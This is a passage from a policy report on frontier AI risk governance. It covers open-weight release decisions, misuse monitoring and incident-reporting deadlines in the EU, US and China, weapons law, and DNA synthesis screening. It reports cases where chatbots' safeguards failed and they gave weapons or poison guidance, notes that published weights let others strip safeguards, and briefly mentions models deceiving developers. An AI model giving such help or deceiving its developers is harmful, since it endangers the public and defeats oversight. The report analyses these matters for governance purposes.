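The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, presumably because general coding skill carries over to hacking. An attacker might make up the difference by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would be more likely to succeed within five attempts (about 94%) than the uncut one within three. This overstates how easily extra attempts make up for the lost data, because real tasks vary in difficulty and some may be beyond the released model however often it tries.

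The comparison is still valuable because few developers measure the same model with and without a safeguard and publish both results. Outsiders can test the released model, but they don't have the version without the safeguard, so only Moonshot can repeat the comparison. The published scores also describe the model before anyone modified it, so they don't show how much training would restore the missing skill. A signatory of the European code would have to find that out.

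Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The principle is clear, but closed models are the wrong measure of an attacker's options. Criminals who use them risk losing their accounts and can't switch off the safeguards in the public versions, while K3.1 Pro comes with no such supervision. DeepSeek's open model is a fairer comparison. The best argument that the cuts mattered is that, by Moonshot's count, they moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it.

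Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells closed models, but open models do help attackers as well as defenders. Attackers can benefit sooner, because they can use a new model on the day it appears, while a hospital has to find the flaw, get a fix and install it.

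TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November, less than two weeks after the announcement. That is little time to learn from how people use the model, since the firewall campaign that Amazon reported lasted about five weeks. The model's size will keep some people from running it, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. But someone without suitable machines can rent them or use the model through another company's service. The release also raised the threshold in the European code's exemption for signatories with weaker models.

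### The company decides whether to publish

To continue the invented example, suppose the company has been selling access to its model through its app and API and now wants to publish the weights. Its limit is ten expected deaths a year. The model adds five with all its safeguards in place, but would add fifteen without the safeguards that publication would remove.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
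|---|---|---|
| EU, if the company signed the Code | Allowed on the best estimate | Barred by the company's own limit |
| United States | Allowed | Allowed, but NIST's draft would question it |
| China | Allowed after filing | Allowed, unless the proposed export controls apply |

In the EU, the company would have to keep the weights private or find safeguards that last. It could also raise its limit, but would have to justify the new one to the AI Office. Even if it hadn't signed the Code, Article 55 would require it to mitigate the risk, and the Commission could restrict the model, which would be most useful before the weights were published.

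In the United States, no federal rule would stop the company from releasing the model, although the White House might ask to test it. If the company followed NIST's draft, the increase from five deaths to fifteen would be a reason to delay or limit the release. The company could also argue that a similar open model already existed, so the marginal risk of its own model would be much smaller than fifteen deaths. California's SB 53 could hold the company to its own published framework, but only if it was large enough to qualify.

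In China, the company could post the weights without filing because the rules cover only services. But if it developed the model in China, it would need to monitor the draft export controls.

The company can't publish the weights in only one country, because a file on an American site can be downloaded anywhere. A licence could forbid Europeans to use the model, but it wouldn't stop them from downloading it. So the European decision effectively decides for all three markets whether the company publishes, as long as it wants to stay in the EU.

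If a company's own risk limit rules out publishing a model's weights, it still has options. It could release a smaller model, or wait until a stronger open model reduces the marginal risk, though the Code has no rule for how much that reduction should count. It could also train a new model without the most dangerous material, give a red team the weights and a budget for retraining them, and publish only if the risk stayed within the limit. Training a new model is expensive, but the company can't filter the training data of a finished one. A developer that might publish its weights should therefore decide before training starts.

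## Watching for misuse and reporting it after release

If the company keeps its weights private and sells access to the model in all three markets, it has to watch how people use the model, act on what it finds and, in some cases, tell the authorities. Most of the reporting rules apply only after somebody has been hurt, so they don't cover the cases in which a warning would be most useful.

### What monitoring is for

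Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to monitor a model from its release until they retire it, mainly to learn whether its risk is still acceptable. They must consider a list of example methods, such as feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. They don't have to adopt every method, but a signatory that offers the model through its own app must monitor it there. Signatories must also look for serious incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell customers and users where to report them.

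The measure doesn't require signatories to close abusers' accounts, because monitoring is meant mainly to provide evidence for the next risk assessment. China's Interim Measures require action against the user but no reassessment of the model's overall risk.

NIST covers monitoring for misuse and reporting it in Objective 6 of its draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-1. It suggests that a developer assign responsibility for responding to incidents, test its own detection systems with red teams, and ask the platforms that distribute its model to monitor for misuse. It also suggests that the developer consider drills for urgent cases and plan for misuse of a model it can no longer withdraw.

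Objective 7 concerns disclosure. NIST recommends that developers publish transparency reports covering evaluation results, safeguards and the criteria for filtering training data, and update them with each major version of a model. Developers can hold back details that would endanger the public or make a safeguard useless. NIST also suggests that each developer define which misuse events it will report, and that it share verified cases in a standard format. Its examples of recipients are incident databases and other developers, not the police or a government agency.

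### Protecting researchers who find flaws

Outside researchers often find weaknesses that a company's staff miss, but a researcher who tests whether a model will help with a weapon looks much like someone who wants the weapon. Without protection, the researcher risks losing their account or being sued.

NIST recommends that developers publish a safe harbour, promising not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow the developer's disclosure policy. It also suggests bounties for finding flaws that could lead to misuse.

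The European protections are firmer but cover fewer people. The Code bans signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators they have given access. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, put public safety at significant risk or use their findings as a threat. Signatories also may not train their models on evaluators' tests without permission, which matters because a model that has seen a test may pass it without being any safer. Someone who finds a flaw through an ordinary account isn't clearly protected. China's Interim Measures require providers to accept complaints from the public but contain no protection for researchers.

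### The deadlines

State laws set the US reporting deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, gives the deadline as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois deadline is also 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

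| Rule | Trigger | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | As above |
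| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Attorney general and state emergency agency |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In California, a suitable authority such as the police |
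| China, Interim Measures | A user's unlawful activity | No fixed deadline | "Relevant authorities" |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | A network incident that officials would class as relatively major or worse | 4 hours for most operators | Provincial cyberspace office |

The European deadlines start when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report can leave out the root cause. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

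Illinois's incident reporting duty may not start when the law takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists it among duties that seem to start on 1 January 2028. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, the 72-hour reporting period begins once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

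China's cybersecurity rules, which the Cyberspace Administration has applied since November 2025, have the shortest reporting deadline in the table, at one hour for operators of critical infrastructure. But the rules concern damage to networks, systems and data, so they would cover a break-in to an AI company's servers but not the use of its model to plan a poisoning.

### A user gets help and nobody is hurt

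Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the company's reviewers find that one account holder spent six weeks getting laboratory help from the model. Its biologists conclude that the help substantially advanced work on a biological weapon, and the company closes the account. It knows of no injury or release of a biological agent, and doesn't know whether the user has a laboratory. Suppose also that the company trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, so the state laws apply.

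**European Union.** The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets reporting deadlines only for cases where a model's involvement has led to harm or a breach, so none applies when a user has obtained instructions but no harm or breach has followed. The closest category is a near miss, defined as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". That definition fits awkwardly, because the user still has the instructions and may use them.

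The AI Office can still learn of a near miss indirectly. If the near miss materially undermines the company's reasons for judging the risk acceptable, the company must repeat its full risk assessment and update its report on the model, explaining what changed and why. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so, then five business days to give the Office the confirmed update. If the reassessment took two months, the Office might not hear of the user until May.

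The EU's Digital Services Act, which is not specific to AI, may impose a faster reporting duty. It requires hosting services to alert the police or judicial authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, including one that has not happened yet but is likely to. It is debatable whether chatbots count as hosting services, which store information at their users' request.

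**United States.** The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) does not require a developer to call the police if it believes a user is about to release a pathogen, though the developer could and should do so. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the one that covers misuse for weapons is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Before the release, no harm has occurred, so there is no critical safety incident and the law's 24-hour reporting rule does not apply.

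Developers in California must report a model that deceives them in a way that raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. The other three kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, so developers don't have to report equally dangerous conduct by a user until it causes harm.

The result would probably be the same in New York, because its list of incidents closely follows California's, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. It would probably be the same in Illinois too. No federal rule fills the gap, and NIST's draft lets the company decide whether such a case belongs in the category it reports.

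California law also protects certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A member of a company's safety team might therefore lawfully report a danger that the company is not required to report.

**China.** If the user reached the model through the company's mainland service, the company would probably have to restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report the case to the authorities. The Interim Measures require this when the use is unlawful, whether or not it causes harm, and preparing a biological attack is a crime before anyone is hurt. The provision sets no deadline for reporting and doesn't name an agency. The duty is less certain if the user might be a scientist doing lawful work.

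China has the widest reporting duty of the three, but its drafters didn't design it for weapons. "Unlawful" also covers much political speech, so the clause that would require a provider to report a user seeking help with a weapon also requires it to report dissidents.

If the user did release something and two people died, the company would have ten days from learning of its model's involvement to tell the EU's AI Office. It would still be uncertain whether the company had to report the deaths in the US. The company could argue that two deaths fall short of California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the state could argue that an attack capable of killing thousands counts as a catastrophic risk materialising, however many people died.

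### Should near misses count?

There are decent reasons for waiting until harm occurs. A death is easier to recognise than "substantial help", which is a matter of judgement. Reporting before then would also require companies to give officials the private conversations of people who may be innocent. In the earlier account-monitoring example, a detector flagged 19 people with serious plans and 1,000 without. A duty to report every flag would make the 19 useful reports hard to find and expose 1,000 innocent users to the police.

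That is a good argument against reporting flags, but a weaker one against reporting the few cases that human reviewers have confirmed. For rare and very severe attacks, near misses are almost all the evidence available before the first disaster. A narrow reporting duty could cover cases where the company's own experts conclude that a user got substantial help towards a CBRN weapon and the company can't establish a legitimate purpose.

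A broader proposal in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require the most advanced developers to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological and chemical threats, within seven days, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Whether the invented case would qualify would depend on how the final text defines an incident.

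### What developers have disclosed

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to.

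The users' intentions are unknown. CybersecAsia notes that similar requests to other companies' chatbots may have been tests of the safeguards, and some of the ChatGPT requests may have been too. But experts who reviewed the ChatGPT exchanges judged some of the answers usable in a mass-casualty attack, so the safeguards failed whatever the users intended.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the fullest account by a developer and covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes cyber campaigns and five biological cases. The users in the biological cases were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

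- One group sought help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more harmful, at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests.
- A researcher planning work on a dangerous animal virus exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because of the filters, the work took place only on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.
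- A third user had a much stronger model draft an entire grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour.
- Two others worked on toxins with both medical and harmful uses, largely unimpeded.

Anthropic designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, so the last three cases passed through mostly as intended. The company concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users, and its evidence supports that for expert work.

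Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. It specifically mentions telling government authorities only in the first, though it says generally that it shared intelligence "where appropriate". The operator of the service behind that first case was back within days. A ban does little to stop such a user, and only a government can find out what is happening in the laboratory.

Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". That goes further than the evidence, since Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states'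 institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic also disclosed six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. If it had worked, California's law would probably not have required a report, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers CBRN weapons and some unsupervised conduct by the model, but not a missile that people build with a model's help. The European reporting deadlines depend on the harm, so a death would be reportable whatever weapon caused it.

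OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams, covert influence operations and surveillance by authoritarian governments (Nimmo, 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). A later report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026), notes that the same people may use different companies' models for different parts of an operation. Each developer may then see only a harmless-looking fragment, which is the best practical argument for sharing near misses.

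Neither company says how many suspicious accounts it investigated or what share it reported to a government.

### What the authorities have received

Official incident figures don't yet exist for the American states. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. New York's annual reports begin in 2028. California's individual incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

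The European Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to manage the risk, but it does not require the same for incident reports. The public may therefore learn of an incident only if the company or the Commission chooses to disclose it.

If California's first figure for misuse incidents is zero, that will mean only that no developer reported actual harm from one. The count would not include Anthropic's five biological cases or any of the ChatGPT users whose requests led to no known injury.

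## Counting the controls that weapons law already supplies

The AI reporting rules would mostly have missed the hypothetical user who spent six weeks getting help with a biological weapon. If he meant to build it, though, he was already breaking older laws in all three jurisdictions. Governments banned these weapons decades before chatbots existed, and they also control many of the materials. NIST tells developers to estimate marginal risk and expects them to account for these barriers. How much a company can subtract from its risk estimate depends on how well the barriers work.

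### Three treaties and a resolution

| Text | What it forbids | What states must do at home | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons, or helping others get them | Prohibit and prevent these acts | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | The same for chemical weapons, and using them | Make these acts crimes | Routine, and on request |
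| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acquiring nuclear weapons, except for five states | No general duty to create crimes | Compulsory only in states without nuclear weapons |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | State support for non-state actors who seek any of these weapons | Outlaw such efforts, including help and finance, and control materials and exports | None |

The United States, China and every EU member belong to all three treaties, and the resolution binds all members of the United Nations. Their nuclear obligations differ, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, China and France keep their nuclear weapons. China is also not in the Australia Group, through which the United States and the EU countries coordinate their export lists for chemical and biological items. The four texts largely leave out radiological weapons, the "R" in CBRN, but a separate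 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism covers them.

The biological and chemical treaties define a weapon mainly by its purpose. A toxic chemical in a factory is lawful, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone plans to poison people with it. The treaties therefore need no amendment to cover weapons made with AI.

*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that the two conventions and Resolution 1540 also cover DNA made to order, and argues that states must control it, including by having suppliers screen orders and customers. The second claim is harder to accept than the first, because the Biological Weapons Convention requires "necessary measures" without listing any. A government can claim that its existing laws are enough, and no inspectorate exists to contradict it.

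### Crimes that already cover users and developers

American federal law makes it a crime to develop or acquire a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Prosecutors can therefore charge a user who hasn't succeeded or hurt anyone. In the EU, criminal law is mostly national, but a 2017 directive requires most member states to punish people who receive training for terrorism. Its preamble counts studying alone on the internet as training if the person intends to commit a terrorist offence. That wording would fit someone who learns from a chatbot. China punishes preparation for a crime as well as attempts, and its Biosecurity Law bans biological weapons outright.

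These laws are harder to apply to developers because they mostly punish people who know what they are helping with. An American statute from 1999 forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher knows the student plans a violent federal crime. The law implementing the chemical weapons treaty forbids knowingly assisting a violator "in any way". China's Biosecurity Law bans helping others to obtain biological weapons by any means. A company whose model answers millions of people doesn't normally know what any one of them intends.

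Once a company's own reviewers conclude that a user is working on a weapon, the company can no longer easily claim ignorance if it keeps serving him. A developer could try to avoid this by not reviewing accounts, but the European Code requires signatories to monitor, and China's Interim Measures require providers to act against unlawful use. American law imposes no such general duty, so developers there still have an incentive not to review accounts.

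### Whether answers and weights count as controlled technology

Export law in all three jurisdictions restricts know-how as well as goods, so sending controlled technical information abroad electronically can require a licence. The rules also cover some unlisted items if they might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, though the conditions for this differ slightly between jurisdictions.

- American regulators count awareness of a high probability as knowledge.
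- The EU's dual-use regulation, which covers items with civilian and military uses, applies its general weapons clause when an exporter is aware of the end use or the authorities have told it.
- China's Export Control Law also applies when an exporter should have known.

It is unsettled how export controls apply to a model's answers. American and European rules generally exempt information that is already public, including a textbook fact that a model repeats. But a model can also combine public facts into instructions that nobody has published. A lawyer could argue that those instructions are new technology, which the company exports when a foreign user receives them. The company would reply that its model only rearranged public knowledge.

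American nuclear law is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On a literal reading, a chatbot could create restricted data by answering a question. The courts have never settled whether the government can enforce the rule against private people who work from public sources. The best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, ended when the government dropped it.

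The rules on weights are slightly clearer. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models weaker than the best open one, much as the European Code does in its security provisions. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule had treated weights as a strategic asset, regardless of how much weapons knowledge the model contained. The EU's list of controlled items has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models, and the exemption for public information would presumably cover published weights. The Chinese proposal of October 2026 on exports of malware-generating AI would come closer to regulating models by what they can do.

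The hypothetical company would be prudent to treat a request from a foreign weapons laboratory as an export question and ordinary chemistry lessons as lawful, though nobody has yet defined the boundary between the two.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can explain how to work with a virus but can't supply one. Many laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, and some print it on site with machines called benchtop synthesisers. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, almost every route to engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on synthetic DNA or RNA. Screening means checking whether an order matches a "sequence of concern", one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

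| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Proposed Biotech Act | Biosecurity Law |
| State in December 2026 | Phasing in, full force in October 2027 | Under negotiation | In force, with no clear screening duty |
| Whose purchases or sales | Purchases with federal life-science funding | All sales of listed products | Unclear |
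| Benchtop machines | Must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised | Must screen automatically | – |
| Records | Screening records, at least eight years | Suspicious transactions, three years | – |

#### The American policy

The US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010. In April 2024 it made screening a condition of federal research funding, though the framework relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the federal health agency ASPR. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline.

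*National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by CITI Program, an American provider of research training, describes the policy's main change as a move from self-attestation to verification. The policy is not yet in full force.

1. The laboratory chooses a supplier from a public list that the health department maintains.
2. The supplier verifies the customer and sends any order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, to a screener that NIST has verified.
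3. The screener checks the order against sequences of concern, using a list and algorithm that NIST maintains, and reports flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI.
4. The supplier reports any concern it can't resolve.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that NIST will also send test orders to check whether the system works. A laboratory can lose its funding immediately for a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. NIST will write binding standards for the physical step that its own AI misuse guidance, a dormant draft, treats as an existing barrier.

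The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Suppliers that serve both covered and privately funded buyers may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later president can revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier. NTI campaigns for that outcome, but the gap it describes follows directly from the policy's scope.

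In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The letter, which GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* reproduces, asks providers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the initial screening. AI developers have an interest in a safeguard that other companies operate, but the manufacturers' signatures suggest that the firms that would bear the cost also want common rules.

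#### Europe and China

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. According to the preamble (Council of the EU copy), member states' requirements now differ, which raises costs for suppliers, especially those with strong security systems. The proposal would make sellers verify that a buyer has a legitimate need, keep listed products from the general public, and require reports of suspicious transactions. It is wider than the American policy because it covers sales outside the EU and private as well as public buyers. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, would go further, recommending procedures like those for the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, with licences for approved end users (EESC 2026).

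None of this is binding yet. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only a first debate on the regulation in June 2026. The Council was still circulating working papers on it in September.

A few sections of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly be read as calling for screening, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025), a presentation for the Asia Centre for Health Security, describes a survey of the Chinese DNA synthesis industry and work at Tianjin University on screening tools. It puts China's market at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about an eighth of the world total of 7.16 billion. China's chemical controls are firmer, since a licensing system for listed chemicals has implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention since the 1990s.

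Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers. That may work for exporters, but it gives suppliers that sell only in their home market no reason to change.

### How complete the screening is

Suppliers have adopted screening unevenly. According to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, screening is cost-effective enough that many companies do it voluntarily. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Both can be true, since many companies may still be a small share of 700, and some may screen without saying so.

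The providers that don't screen matter most for misuse. Ordinary customers go to the big providers, but someone with bad intentions has a reason to look for one with weak screening. IFP reports that in several red-team studies a determined buyer could still obtain hazardous sequences, and that two decades of voluntary measures haven't produced enough screening coverage.

IFP estimates that about 80% of providers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from the funder Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030 that include screening by more than 80% of providers and correct identification of dangerous sequences by 90%. Sentinel Bio helped develop the strategy that IFP published, so the two 80% figures aren't independent.

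If the world met both goals, and the 90% applied to providers that screen, an order to a randomly chosen provider would meet effective screening 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who needed orders from three such providers would be flagged at least once about 98% of the time, if the checks were independent. Screening at that level would protect the public mainly through the risk of getting caught, which requires that reports reach the police and that outsiders can't easily tell which providers are weak. Sentinel Bio lists the second condition as a separate goal.

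### Whether material controls can stand in for model safeguards

Some of the arguments for relying on controls on materials are strong. A DNA supplier's check applies whichever model the buyer used, including a downloaded one with its refusals removed. It may also burden honest users less than a chatbot that refuses biology questions. ChinaTalk points out that ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years, so a short check hardly slows research.

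The company's hypothetical example has 10 expected deaths a year without the model and 15 with it. If that estimate ignored controls on materials, accounting for them could change it.

| Attempts that controls stop, without the model | Attempts that controls stop, with the model | Expected deaths without the model | Expected deaths with the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 15 | 5 |
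| 50% | 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Controls that stop nine in ten attempts cut the model's added risk by 90%, from five deaths to half a death. In the last row, the model also helps attackers get past the controls, so twice as many get through and the added risk is two deaths, four times as high as in the row above. A company that assumed the controls would work equally well with or without the model would miss this increase.

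NIST's AI 800-1 lists DNA screening among the existing defences that developers can consider, and suggests considering how models might strengthen them. It also warns that models could help people find alternatives when a preferred material is unavailable, or get around biosecurity controls. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* says that specialised biological AI tools may also weaken screening, and describes a Google DeepMind prototype for watermarking AI-designed proteins so that suppliers could recognise them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* calls synthesis and export controls the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but finds that oversight and enforcement have not kept up as technical barriers fall.

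Screening also does little to stop buyers with good credentials. The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases would probably pass a customer check. A state programme can avoid screening by making its own DNA.

Few specialists propose relying on one kind of control. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports on a RAND study with nine measures, ranging from managing access to information to disrupting access to materials. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* would connect the layers by requiring laboratories to prove they meet biosafety standards before they get access to models with high-risk biological abilities.

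The material barrier also varies by weapon. It is strongest for nuclear weapons, because states and international inspectors guard the necessary materials. Chemical controls cover the listed substances well, but many toxic industrial chemicals have ordinary uses and are less strictly controlled. The barrier has been weakest for biological weapons, because organisms reproduce and the screening rules are unfinished.

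The company should be most careful about taking credit for screening when it considers publishing its weights. Others could then remove the model's safeguards, and without them it would add 15 expected deaths a year, above the company's limit of ten. Counting screening that stops 90% of attempts would reduce the figure to 1.5 and allow publication. But the company doesn't run the screening, which isn't yet in full force in any of the three markets. A later American president could also weaken it, and the weights would still be public. A signatory of the European Code could list the loss of screening among the conditions that would undermine its reasoning, but for a published model that warning would come too late to be much use.

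Cyberattacks have no checkpoint like the DNA order, because attackers don't need to buy anything a supplier could refuse to ship. All three jurisdictions punish hacking, and American and European export lists cover some purpose-built intrusion software, though probably not a general-purpose model. The remaining barrier is the victim's own security, and models that find flaws faster can help attackers get past it. The company can include DNA screening in its biological threat profiles, with the coverage and date it assumed, but it has no comparable figure for ransomware.
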